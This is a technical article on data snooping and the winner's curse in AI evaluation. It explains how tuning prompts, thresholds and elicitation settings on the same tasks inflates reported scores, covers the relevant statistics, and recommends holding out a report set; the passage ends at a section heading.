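# Data snooping when evaluation thresholds and elicitation settings are tuned

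## How tuning on an evaluation inflates its score

Data snooping is the use of the same data both to choose something and to judge it. In AI evaluation, it happens when an evaluator tries several prompts, tools, token budgets or scoring rules on one set of test questions and reports the best score as the model's performance. That score comes partly from the settings and partly from luck on those particular questions, which won't carry over to new ones. Because of this luck, the chosen settings score higher, on average, on the questions used to choose them than on fresh questions of the same kind. This average difference is selection optimism, which many authors call the winner's curse.

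The problem has a long history in finance. Cowles (1933), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, compared investment advisers' records with what chance would have produced. He tracked more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions over four and a half years, according to *Eighty One Years Later* (2013), a post on an index provider's Indexology Blog. He found that the advisers did poorly on average and that any appearance of skill was most probably luck.

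*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using a set of data more than once for inference or model selection, and illustrates it with a newsletter scam. A swindler mails a free market forecast to a large number of people. Half the letters predict that the market will rise next week, and half that it will fall. The following week, only the people who got the correct forecast receive another, split in the same way. If the swindler starts with 102,400 people, 100 of them will have received only correct forecasts after ten weeks. Some of them may pay for the eleventh because they cannot see the letters that failed, just as a reader who sees only the winning score of an evaluation cannot see the settings that scored lower.

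### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a university wants to know whether a language model can grade essays. Each essay is a task, and the model succeeds if its grade matches a human marker's. The university has to write a prompt, decide whether to include the marking scheme, set the sampling temperature (how random the output is) and limit the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model and these choices together are a configuration. Any choice that serves to bring out what the model can do is an elicitation setting.

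*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes a real evaluation of this kind, using Claude, Gemini and GPT. The researchers varied whether the prompt included a rubric, whether it stated how common each grade is, and how it told the model to arrive at a mark. For each model, they picked the prompt with the smallest error against human marks on a calibration set, then used it at three institutions. Picking a separate prompt for each institution was unstable with the number of assignments they had, as one would expect if many of the differences between prompts were noise.

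An evaluator can also tune a cut-off, which sorts single outputs, or a decision threshold, which applies to the overall result. If the model marks essays out of 100 and 40 is a pass, 40 is the cut-off. If the university will adopt the system only when at least 85% of its grades match the human ones, 85% is the decision threshold. When either number is tuned on the same essays that supply the published score, luck affects the result, just as it does when prompts are tuned that way.

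Evaluators have a good reason to tune. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different prompt template can change both a model's score and its rank among other models, so one untested prompt may badly understate what the model can do.

### The best of twenty

Say the evaluator tries 20 configurations on 200 essays, and say that all 20 are equally good: over an endless supply of similar essays, each would match the human marker half the time. On any particular 200 essays a configuration will rarely score exactly 50%. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate because of which tasks happened to be in the sample. For a true success rate $p$ and $n$ tasks it is

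$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the truth, and about 95% within two.

If a model's true score is 50%, a single measured score is as likely to land above 50% as below it. The better of two independent scores lands below 50% only if both do, which happens about one time in four. The best of 20 lands below 50% only if all 20 do, which happens less than once in a million. Each score is unbiased on its own, but reporting only the highest biases the result upward.

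*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the expected maximum of the noise in 20 independent scores, if that noise is bell-shaped, as 0.418 times the square root of the summed variances (squared standard errors). If the variances are equal, the best score is on average $0.418 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 1.87$ standard errors too high. With a standard error of 3.5 points, that is about 7 points, so the evaluator would report about 57% for a configuration whose true rate is 50%.

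Papers on this subject often use a rougher formula, the standard error times $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ for $K$ configurations. It gives an upper limit on the expected inflation. For $K = 20$, the limit is 8.7 points, while the expected value is 6.6. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies the formula to the tuning of an agent program, the code that surrounds a model and runs it through a task in steps. With 10 to about 30 candidates and one run each on 48 tasks, the limit was 0.05–0.06 on the study's composite score, and the researchers re-measured three results that rested on single runs before reporting them. Four runs per candidate halved the limit. Extra runs reduce only the luck from the model's own randomness, not the luck in the selection of tasks, because every run uses the same 48.

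### Why shared tasks reduce the excess

The figure of 6.6 points assumes that the 20 scores are independent, as if each configuration were tested on its own 200 essays. Evaluators usually test every configuration on the same tasks, which makes the scores correlated. Some essays are hard to grade under any prompt, and a sample with many of them lowers all 20 scores.

If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, each configuration's luck splits into a shared part and a part of its own. A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on an unrelated matching problem, uses the same decomposition. In the present notation it reads

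$$\text{luck}_k = \text{SE} \times \left(\sqrt{\rho}\;\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_k\right),$$

where $\xi_0$ and all the $\xi_k$ are independent random draws with mean zero and variance one. The shared draw $\xi_0$ moves every score by the same amount. It cannot change which configuration wins, and it averages to zero. Only the configurations' own parts compete, and their spread is smaller by the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 0.45, and 6.6 points shrink to about 3. In the essay example a correlation of 0.8 means that any two configurations get the same result, right or wrong, on about 90% of the essays, so the contest between them turns on the remaining 20.

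The following table gives the expected excess for equally good configurations on 200 tasks with a true rate of 50%. It follows from the values that Viakhirev and colleagues computed.

| Configurations tried | Excess in standard errors | Points, independent scores | Points, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
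| 50 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

Most of the damage comes early: the first ten attempts cost more than the next forty.

Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the effect on eight configurations of one small language model, which differed in temperature, in the number of worked examples in the prompt, and in whether the model reasoned step by step. The results of every pair of configurations were positively correlated on all four benchmarks. On 64 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, the largest upward error among the eight scores averaged 5.15 points. Independent scores with the same standard error would have given roughly 8.5, which suggests a correlation near 0.6. The winner's score was too high by a smaller amount, about 3.5 points, because the configurations differed in true accuracy and the better ones often won on merit. When the researchers instead drew a separate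 set of eight questions for each configuration, the winner's excess rose to about 21 points. Much of that increase comes from using fewer questions, since a score on 8 questions has 2.8 times the standard error of a score on 64.

### What luck looks like in real prompt tuning

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared the gains from automatic tuning with what luck alone would give. One experiment used SkillOpt, a program in which a language model repeatedly edits a page of instructions for another model and keeps an edit only if the score rises. After 20 checks on the same 50 maths tasks, the score had risen by 6.0 points. To simulate luck, the researchers took the differences in score on each task between the final and original instructions, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random, and kept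 the best of 20 simulated results. Over 20,000 repetitions, the median best gain was 6.2 points. On 250 tasks not used in the tuning, the actual gain was 0.4 points.

GEPA, another prompt-tuning program, also gained 6.0 points on tasks from the same benchmark, though on a composite score. It compared only three candidates, on 100 tasks. In simulations of that comparison, luck alone produced a median gain of 1.9 points and exceeded 4.9 points only one time in 20. On held-out tasks, 4.4 points of GEPA's gain remained. A six-point gain therefore reflected almost no real improvement after 20 attempts on 50 tasks, but a substantial one after three attempts on 100 tasks.

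The simulation is a rough guide because it treats successive edits as unrelated, when each one builds on the last. Even a large gain during tuning may not carry over to held-out data. With a second model, SkillOpt raised its score on a reading benchmark by 15.6 points during tuning, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. The researchers had no simulation of chance gains to compare with that run.

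*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure the inflation from choosing among versions of a model saved during training. The researchers split the tasks into halves, choose a version using one half, and score it on both. If the gain is larger on the half used to choose the version, the difference is selection optimism.

### The statistical terms

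Return to the 20 configurations, and say the winner matches the human marker on 115 of the 200 essays, or 57.5%.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if there is no real effect. For one configuration with a true rate of 50%, the chance of 115 or more matches is 0.020. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. The p-value is commonly misread as the probability that the configuration is no better than 50%.

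A confidence interval is a range around the score. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% intervals should contain the true rate in 95 of every 100 repetitions. The usual interval is the score plus or minus about two standard errors, which here is 50.6% to 64.4%.

Both calculations are valid for a configuration that the evaluator fixed before seeing any results, but wrong for one chosen because it scored highest in a search. If 20 independent configurations all have a true rate of 50%, the chance that at least one reaches 115 is about one in three.

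The Bonferroni correction is the simplest fix. It multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so 0.020 becomes 0.40, which is no longer significant. A configuration now needs 121 matches to pass at the 0.05 level, up from 113 when only one configuration is tested. The correction controls the familywise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim of improvement among all the claims tested. It is valid however the scores are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. When scores are strongly correlated, that sum is well above the actual chance, so the correction is stricter than necessary. White wanted to avoid such bounds, so his test takes the correlations into account.

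The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. The evaluator draws 200 essays at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator scores the configuration on this resample and repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the scores estimates the standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them serves as a confidence interval. With several configurations, the evaluator has to use the same resampled essays for all of them, because drawing separately for each would lose the correlation between their scores.

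Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use a bootstrap in *SOTA or Luck?* to correct the winning score itself. Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, which had 173 entries on its leaderboard at the time. They drew resamples of about 270 tasks, because full-size resamples can be unreliable when the top entries are nearly tied. For each resample, they ranked all the entries and recorded how far the winner's score on the resample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. Rescaled to 500 tasks, the average excess was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This correction is larger than the median rise in the leaderboard's top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points across 13 rises.

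### Luck, different tasks and reused tasks

Selection optimism shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so using 800 essays instead of 200 would halve it. Xu and colleagues note that the effect persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise, not from leaked questions.

A tuned score can also mislead even when luck plays little part. A prompt tuned on history essays may do just as well on a thousand new ones and then fail on laboratory reports, because it suits something particular to history essays. Testing on more history essays would not reveal this, so the drop in performance on other kinds of task has to be measured separately. The correction of Xu and colleagues accounts only for the sampling of tasks from the benchmark's own population, and they say its relevance to real use depends on how representative the benchmark is.

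Held-out tasks protect against inflated scores only as long as they aren't used to choose prompts or settings. SkillOpt checks its edits on tasks held out from the ones that prompted the edits, but in the maths experiment it returned to the same 50 tasks 20 times, which made them tuning tasks. Evaluators also do this by hand when they score the chosen prompt on held-out essays, dislike the result, rewrite the prompt and score it on those essays again. The reported score is then again the best of several, and often nobody has counted how many.

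## Deciding what the reported score should estimate

Suppose a search over prompts selects one whose agreement with the human marker is 57.5%. That score can be too high as an estimate of one quantity and too low as an estimate of another. A department that will use the prompt next term needs to know how well it will do on new essays. A company that repeats the tuning for every client cares more about how well the tuning usually turns out. Whoever paid for the tuning may only want to know how much it improved on the old prompt. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the question is how much a determined outsider could get the model to do.

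### Four targets

Write $\mu(w,a)$ for the average score of configuration $a$ on task $w$ over many runs. If a prompt grades one particular essay correctly in 70% of runs, $\mu$ is 0.7. The accuracy of the chosen configuration $\hat a$ on fresh tasks is then

$$A(\hat a) = \mathbb{E}_W[\mu(W,\hat a)],$$

where $W$ is a random new task of the same kind and $\mathbb{E}_W$ is the average over such tasks. The configuration stays fixed and only the task changes. Anyone about to use that configuration needs this number.

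A reported score can depend on the agent program as well as the model, but readers often attribute it to the model alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different agent programs rank the same models in the same order. Agreement, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the estimate was very uncertain (0.00 to 0.58). The paper recommends testing several agent programs if the claim concerns the model. If the claim concerns the system as deployed, the agent program is part of what the evaluator is measuring.

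The average result of rerunning the whole tuning procedure is a different target. Zhang and colleagues define it for a tuner with budget $B$, which ran from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens in their experiments. The tuner takes a tuning set $D$ and returns a configuration $\hat a(B;D)$. The target is

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu\left(W^{\text{new}},\hat a(B;D)\right)\right],$$

and the average now runs over the tuning set and the tuner's own randomness as well as the new task. Imagine that the university repeated its search on three separate batches of essays and got prompts with true rates of 60%, 56% and 49%. $A(\hat a)$ is 60% for the first prompt, while the best guess at $\theta(B)$ from the three searches is 55%. Testing the first prompt on thousands of fresh essays would pin down $A(\hat a)$ and leave $\theta(B)$ uncertain, because one search is a single draw from all the searches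 that could have happened. The two targets coincide only if the tuner returns the same configuration whatever data it gets, which is how Zhang and colleagues fit a fixed baseline into the formula.

The gain over a baseline configuration $a_0$ is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_W[\mu(W,\hat a)-\mu(W,a_0)].$$

Replacing the first term with $\theta(B)$ gives the expected gain from the tuning procedure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such a gain through the difference on each task. Suppose the tuned prompt matches the marker on 115 of 200 fresh essays and the baseline does so on 100, with only the tuned prompt matching on 25 essays and only the baseline on 10. The gain is 7.5 points. Its standard error is 2.9 points if the evaluator uses the differences and 5.0 if they treat the two scores as unrelated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this reduction comes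 from the covariance between the two sets of results and requires no extra data.

Last, the most that someone could get from the model is

$$M(\mathcal{S}) = \max_{a\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_W[\mu(W,a)],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains every configuration within that person's reach. In AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. $M$ therefore has no definite value until the evaluator says whose reach $\mathcal{S}$ describes. Since $\hat a$ can't beat the best configuration in the set it belongs to, $A(\hat a)$ is a lower bound on $M$.

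### The benchmark or tasks like it

All four definitions refer to fresh tasks, but a published score may describe only the benchmark's own tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of $n$ tasks, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mu(w_i,a)$. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential tasks similar to those in the benchmark, $\mathbb{E}_W[\mu(W,a)]$.

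The plain average of the scores estimates both, with different error bars. If someone repeated a measurement of benchmark accuracy, the tasks would be the same, so only the model's randomness could change the result. A repeat for generalized accuracy would use new tasks, and the luck of the draw would come on top. For $n$ tasks with $R$ runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variances in a form equivalent to

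$$\text{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{R}\right),\qquad \text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nR}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance across runs on a single task, averaged over tasks.

Suppose a model grades 200 essays five times each. It always grades 40% of them correctly, never grades another 40% correctly, and has an even chance of grading each of the rest correctly. Then $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is 0.20 and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is 0.05.

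| What the score is about | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New essays of the same kind | (0.20 + 0.05/5) / 200 | 3.2 points |
| These 200 essays | 0.05 / 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| Neither: 1,000 runs treated as independent | 0.25 / 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The last row is a common mistake. Its error bar is too narrow or too wide by a factor of about two, depending on what the score should estimate. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same in real data from 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. When the intervals accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were too close to separate. More runs would help little, since even an unlimited number would narrow the median model's interval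 by only 14% compared with a single run per problem.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes two groups of questions on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Performance varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, and more between repeated attempts at the same question when the task was to judge whether an argument is valid. If both groups had the same number of questions and runs per question, the table score would have a wider error bar than the argument score as an estimate of generalized accuracy, but a narrower one as an estimate of benchmark accuracy.

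Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the fixed benchmark the right target for comparing two models on the same published problems or auditing a fixed bank of questions. A tuned score, however, nearly always needs to estimate performance beyond the benchmark. The best of 20 prompts matched the marker on 115 of these 200 essays. If the model gives the same answer every time, that is the prompt's exact accuracy on the benchmark, but selection makes it an optimistic forecast for other essays.

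The wider reading also has a weakness, because it treats the tasks as a random sample from some population. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and they call this reading of their own results an idealisation.

### Choosing the best setting for each task

$M$ uses one configuration for all tasks. A more generous score counts a task as solved if any of several settings solved it. Here are the results for three settings, each run once on the same ten tasks.

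| Setting | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |
| C | 2, 6, 8, 9 | 40% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 9 | 90% |

Picking a setting at random for each task gives 50% on average, and always using B gives 60%. A user can get 90% only by knowing in advance which setting suits each task, or by trying all three and recognising the right answer.

The 90% also comes from three attempts per task, while the 60% comes from one. If B has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each run, three runs of B alone would solve a task at least once with probability $1-0.4^3$, or 93.6%, and the 90% would be no evidence that A and C contribute anything. But if B solves the same six tasks on every run, three runs of it still give 60%, and the other settings add 30 points. The table is consistent with both cases, so to distinguish them the evaluator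 has to run B three times and count the tasks it solves at least once.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, expresses the distinction in two formulas. The best single choice for task $w$ succeeds with probability $\max_a \mu(w,a)$. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability $1-\prod_a\left(1-\mu(w,a)\right)$. For ten options, each with a 10% chance, the first formula gives 10% and the second 65%. Data with one run per option can't separate the two, because every estimated success rate is then 0 or 1 and the formulas give the same number. Chen applied both to 11 language models with 30 stored answers per question. The gap was 0.4 points on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions).

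Researchers who build solvers for logic problems had already encountered this problem. They used to run every solver once on each problem and treat the fastest time as the performance of an ideal selector. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed that this method would make a collection of identical copies of one randomized solver appear to beat a single copy. They also ran 21 randomized solvers 50 times each on 50 problems. With a heavy penalty for unsolved problems, the usual method gave the ideal selector an average time of 5,961 seconds, while picking the solver with the best average on each problem gave 8,367 seconds.

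Language models show the same effect, and the score is unstable when each model is run only once. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that the any-model score for one pair of models could be anywhere from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which stored answer the evaluator kept. Picking the better model for each problem was worth an estimated 0.58 points. Averaging several runs before picking reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues ran 21 models ten times per question, and choosing the model with the best average on each question still inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

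Fresh runs give a direct check. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies models that answer a question several times and take a majority vote. Choosing the best number of answers for each problem seemed to add 14 points for one small model and 17 for another. When the researchers chose the number on half of the answers and scored it on the other half, the results fell by 2.2 and 2.6 points. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) counts an option for a question only if it succeeds in two independent runs. This removes most lucky successes, but it tends to give low estimates because a good but variable option has to succeed twice.

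An even more ambitious target is the share of tasks that the model could solve given enough attempts. Ye shows that the data support only a lower bound on this share. A task that the model fails 100 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would very probably include a success.

### Which error matters in a risk evaluation

An evaluator who looks for dangerous capabilities usually wants $M$ and reports the best score from a search. Call that score $S$. Its error is

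$$S-M = \underbrace{\left(S-A(\hat a)\right)}_{\text{luck}} - \underbrace{\left(M-A(\hat a)\right)}_{\text{missed elicitation}}.$$

On average, the luck term equals the selection optimism, which pushes the score up, while missed elicitation pulls it down. Suppose the chosen prompt has a true rate of 55% and three points of luck, so the reported score is 58%. If a skilled attacker could reach 70%, the score is 12 points too low. If 55% is the most that anyone could get, it is three points too high. The two errors need not cancel. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh tasks reveals the luck, but missed elicitation depends on configurations that nobody tried, so the evaluation has no data on it.

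AISI treats understating a model's capabilities as the error to avoid, and cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. This view can easily lead evaluators to tolerate some inflation in scores, because a missed capability may cause irreversible harm, while a second test can clear a false alarm.

Attackers can also benefit from lucky successes that an evaluator would discard. Someone trying to break into a computer can make fifty attempts and see at once which one worked, so success on any attempt is the right measure of that threat. (The university can't use luck this way, because it can't tell which of three grades is right without marking the essay itself.) The attacker's ability to retry is a reason to measure success over a stated number of attempts, but it doesn't justify presenting the top score of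 a search as the success rate of one attempt.

Inflation also causes its own problems, such as false trends. In the essay example, with a correlation of 0.8 between scores, an evaluator who tried two equally good prompts on last year's model and fifty on this year's would see an average improvement of 2.7 points even if the two models were identical.

The same problem affects comparisons when one developer searches harder than another, or when a tuned configuration is compared with an untuned one. Zhang and colleagues compared tuned prompts with default ones on maths questions, for eleven models at four budgets. After a random search, the winner's score led to the same verdict as their reference value in only 21 of 44 cases. Luck explains only part of the disagreement, because the reference value weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, and the winning prompt can truly beat the default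 even when the reference value falls below it. Still, a reader who took the winner's score as the typical result of tuning would often have drawn the wrong conclusion.

An inflated score can also trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need. If a developer restricts any model whose measured pass rate reaches 60%, a model with a true rate of 58% will be restricted when luck adds three points to its score. Legitimate users then lose access, and the staff who build the restrictions have less time for a model that needs them.

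On balance, the case for tolerating inflation is weak, because selection optimism makes a poor safety margin. The optimism is large when the task set is small and nearly vanishes when the set is very large, even though the danger from weak elicitation is the same in both cases. The evaluator can remove the optimism by trying as many configurations as before on the tuning set and then scoring the best one on fresh tasks. To allow for elicitation that nobody has tried, the evaluator can lower the decision threshold by a stated amount.

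## Dividing the tasks and recording the search

Fresh tasks of the right kind are seldom available once a search has finished, so an evaluator has to set some aside before it starts. Take the university with its 200 marked essays. It wants to tune a prompt and then publish a score that will hold for next term's essays. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the essays into a tuning set and a report set before running anything.
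2. Tune on the tuning set for as long as the budget allows, and record every configuration.
3. Freeze one configuration, including its prompt, tools, agent program, sampling settings, token budget, grader and any cut-off.
4. Run it once on the report set.
5. Report that score, whatever it turns out to be, with its error bar.

"Once" means one planned evaluation, which can include several runs per essay if the evaluator chose the number beforehand and averages all the runs. The evaluator can also run the baseline configuration on the same report essays, having fixed it before tuning. The difference between the baseline and tuned scores measures the gain.

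*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives third-party evaluators much the same advice. The Network counts tuning on the tasks that supply the final score among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation. The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes *Best Practice* as the Network's first best-practice guidance.

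### Why one untouched run needs no correction

The Bonferroni correction gets stricter as the evaluator tries more configurations. A score from an untouched report set doesn't need this correction, even if the evaluator tried thousands of configurations and didn't count them.

Call the frozen configuration $\hat a$ and the report tasks $W_1,\dots,W_m$. The choice of $\hat a$ may depend on the tuning scores, the evaluator's hunches and any number of abandoned attempts. None of these depends on which tasks landed in the report set. Learning which configuration won therefore reveals nothing about the report tasks, which are still a random sample of tasks of that kind. So for any configuration $a$ that might have won, the expected report score is

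$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{report}} \mid \hat a = a] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[\mu(W_i,a)] = A(a).$$

The score is right on average for whichever configuration the search produced. The number of attempts appears nowhere in the formula.

The same reasoning applies to false claims. Suppose the university will claim that its prompt beats 50% only if the p-value on the report set is below 0.05. If the frozen prompt's true rate is 50% or lower, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. This is true for every prompt the search might have selected, so it is also true on average over all possible searches. With 100 report essays, the prompt needs 59 matches, whether the search tried 20 prompts or 1,000. Under a Bonferroni correction on all 200 essays, the selected prompt would need 121 matches after 20 attempts and 128 after 1,000, and the evaluator would have to know the number of attempts.

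Likewise, in White's newsletter swindle, a reader who ignores the ten correct forecasts and judges the newsletter only by the eleventh will find it right half the time, no matter how many letters went out at the start.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) state the same condition for rules that assign treatments or discounts to people. The rule has to be statistically independent of the data used to evaluate it, which researchers can achieve by optimising on one sample and testing on another.

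### What breaks the argument

The proof requires that the report tasks had no influence on the choice. It is easy to violate this without noticing.

Related tasks are a common cause. Suppose the 200 essays answer 40 assignments, with five essays on each. If the evaluator puts 50 essays in the report set at random, more than 99% of them will share an assignment with at least one tuning essay. Tuning may fit the prompt to something particular to these assignments, such as a point that markers kept rewarding, and the prompt will then do well on the report essays for the same reason. Its score is a fair estimate for new essays on the same 40 assignments but probably too high for new assignments. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping related tasks in the same set, for example by using 30 assignments for tuning and the other 10 for reporting. The same applies to questions generated from one template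 or coding tasks from one software project.

Peeking at the report essays also breaks the condition. An evaluator who notices that many of them are about chemistry may add a line about chemistry to the prompt. Nobody can say how much this inflates the score, because the hunch leaves no record that a statistical correction could use. The Network tells evaluators not to look at the report tasks at all during tuning.

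Some evaluators test several finalists on the report set and publish the best score. With five equally good finalists, 50 report essays and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the best score is about 3.7 points too high on average. That is more than the 3.0 points from choosing the best of 20 on all 200 essays, because the report set is much smaller. An evaluator who wants to test five finalists can report all five scores, with a correction for five comparisons.

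Trying another prompt on the report set after a bad result has a similar effect. With 50 essays and the same correlation, it can raise the reported score by as much as 1.8 points when the two prompts are equally good. This is hard for a reader to detect, because the report would look the same if the researcher had liked the first score and stopped there.

Splitting the tasks also can't remove a bias in the grading. Bastani and colleagues show this for decision rules whose benefits researchers estimate with a predictive model, because nobody observed what would have happened under the new rule. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities where, by design, no placement rule could raise employment above the level under random placement. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of around 60%. They also prove that choosing the rule with one dataset and model and judging it with another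 does not solve the problem. Optimisation favours the cases where the first model overestimates the benefit, and a second model of the same type can overestimate it in the same cases.

A language model that grades answers could cause the same problem in an AI evaluation. If it gives extra credit for length, tuning will favour prompts that produce long answers, and scores will be inflated on untouched tasks too. The evaluator should therefore check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, as the Network recommends.

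Researchers sometimes hold out data to check a model's predictions but don't use it to evaluate the decision rule chosen with that model. Bastani and colleagues searched a decade of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. All but two relied on a predictive model to judge the new decision rule, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model to choose the rule and to judge it. Eleven held out a test set to check the model's predictions but never used it to evaluate the rule, and reported the training model's estimate of the benefit. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. Someone evaluating an AI system would make the equivalent mistake by validating an automated grader on held-out essays and then publishing the winning prompt's score from the tuning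 set.

### How many tasks to hold back

The Network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. The exploratory set has two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers. As a rule of thumb, the tuning set gets 70–80% of the tasks and the report set gets 20–30%. The Network adds in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large collection doesn't need to use 70–80% of it for tuning.

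Absolute size matters as much for the report set, because the standard error depends on the number of tasks, not on their share of the total. At a pass rate of 50%, a quarter of 2,000 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points. A quarter of 200 tasks is 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points, so a score of 50% is compatible with any true rate from about 36% to 64%. Holding back half of the 200 reduces the standard error to 5.0 points.

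Families of related tasks make matters worse. If a prompt grades one essay on an assignment correctly, it is more likely to grade the others correctly too, so each additional essay on that assignment adds less information. For families of $k$ tasks whose results have correlation $r$, a report set of $m$ tasks is worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(k-1)r}$$

unrelated ones. With $k=5$ and $r=0.3$, 50 tasks carry the information of $50/2.2$, or about 23. (The correlation here is between one configuration's results on two tasks. The 0.8 above is between two configurations' scores on the same tasks.)

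| Report tasks, out of 200 | Standard error, unrelated tasks | Standard error, families of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 7.9 points | 11.7 points |
| 50 (25%) | 7.1 points | 10.5 points |
| 60 (30%) | 6.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 100 (50%) | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |

Comparing the tuned prompt with the baseline on the same essays helps, but a small report set can still be too noisy to show a real gain. In the earlier example, a gain of 7.5 points on 200 fresh essays had a standard error of 2.9 points. On 100 essays, the standard error would be 4.1 points, which leaves the same gain just short of two standard errors. On 50, it would be 5.8 points, and the gain could easily be luck.

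A larger report set leaves fewer tasks for tuning, so the search will pick a slightly worse configuration on average. Suppose the true rates of 20 prompts are spread around their average with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points, and each prompt's own luck on the tuning set has a standard deviation $s$. If both are bell-shaped, the winner's true rate exceeds the average by

$$1.87 \times \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}.$$

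If the prompts' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, $s$ is 1.8 points with 150 tuning essays and 2.2 points with 100. The winner's true score is then 4.8 points above the average prompt's with 150 tuning essays and 4.5 points above it with 100. Moving 50 essays from tuning to reporting therefore lowers real performance by 0.3 points and cuts the standard error from 7.1 points to 5.0. Tuning on only 50 essays would lower real performance by about 0.9 points compared with tuning on 150.

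For 200 tasks, then, an even split looks better than the Network's percentages, but the calculation assumes a fixed list of prompts. An automatic tuner that rewrites the prompt based on individual failures may need more tuning tasks, so an evaluator who uses one on a small benchmark has good reason to collect more tasks. Another way to use a small collection is to split it repeatedly, so that tasks used for tuning in some splits are used for evaluation in others.

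The Network advises evaluators to check on the exploratory set that results are broadly consistent with published ones, because a provider may serve a faulty or degraded version of a model. This advice is also a little optimistic. At a pass rate of 50%, a score on five tasks has a standard error of 22 points. Such a score would reveal that a model had stopped working, but not that it had lost ten points. The tuning set is much better suited to this check.

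### Repairing failures during the final run
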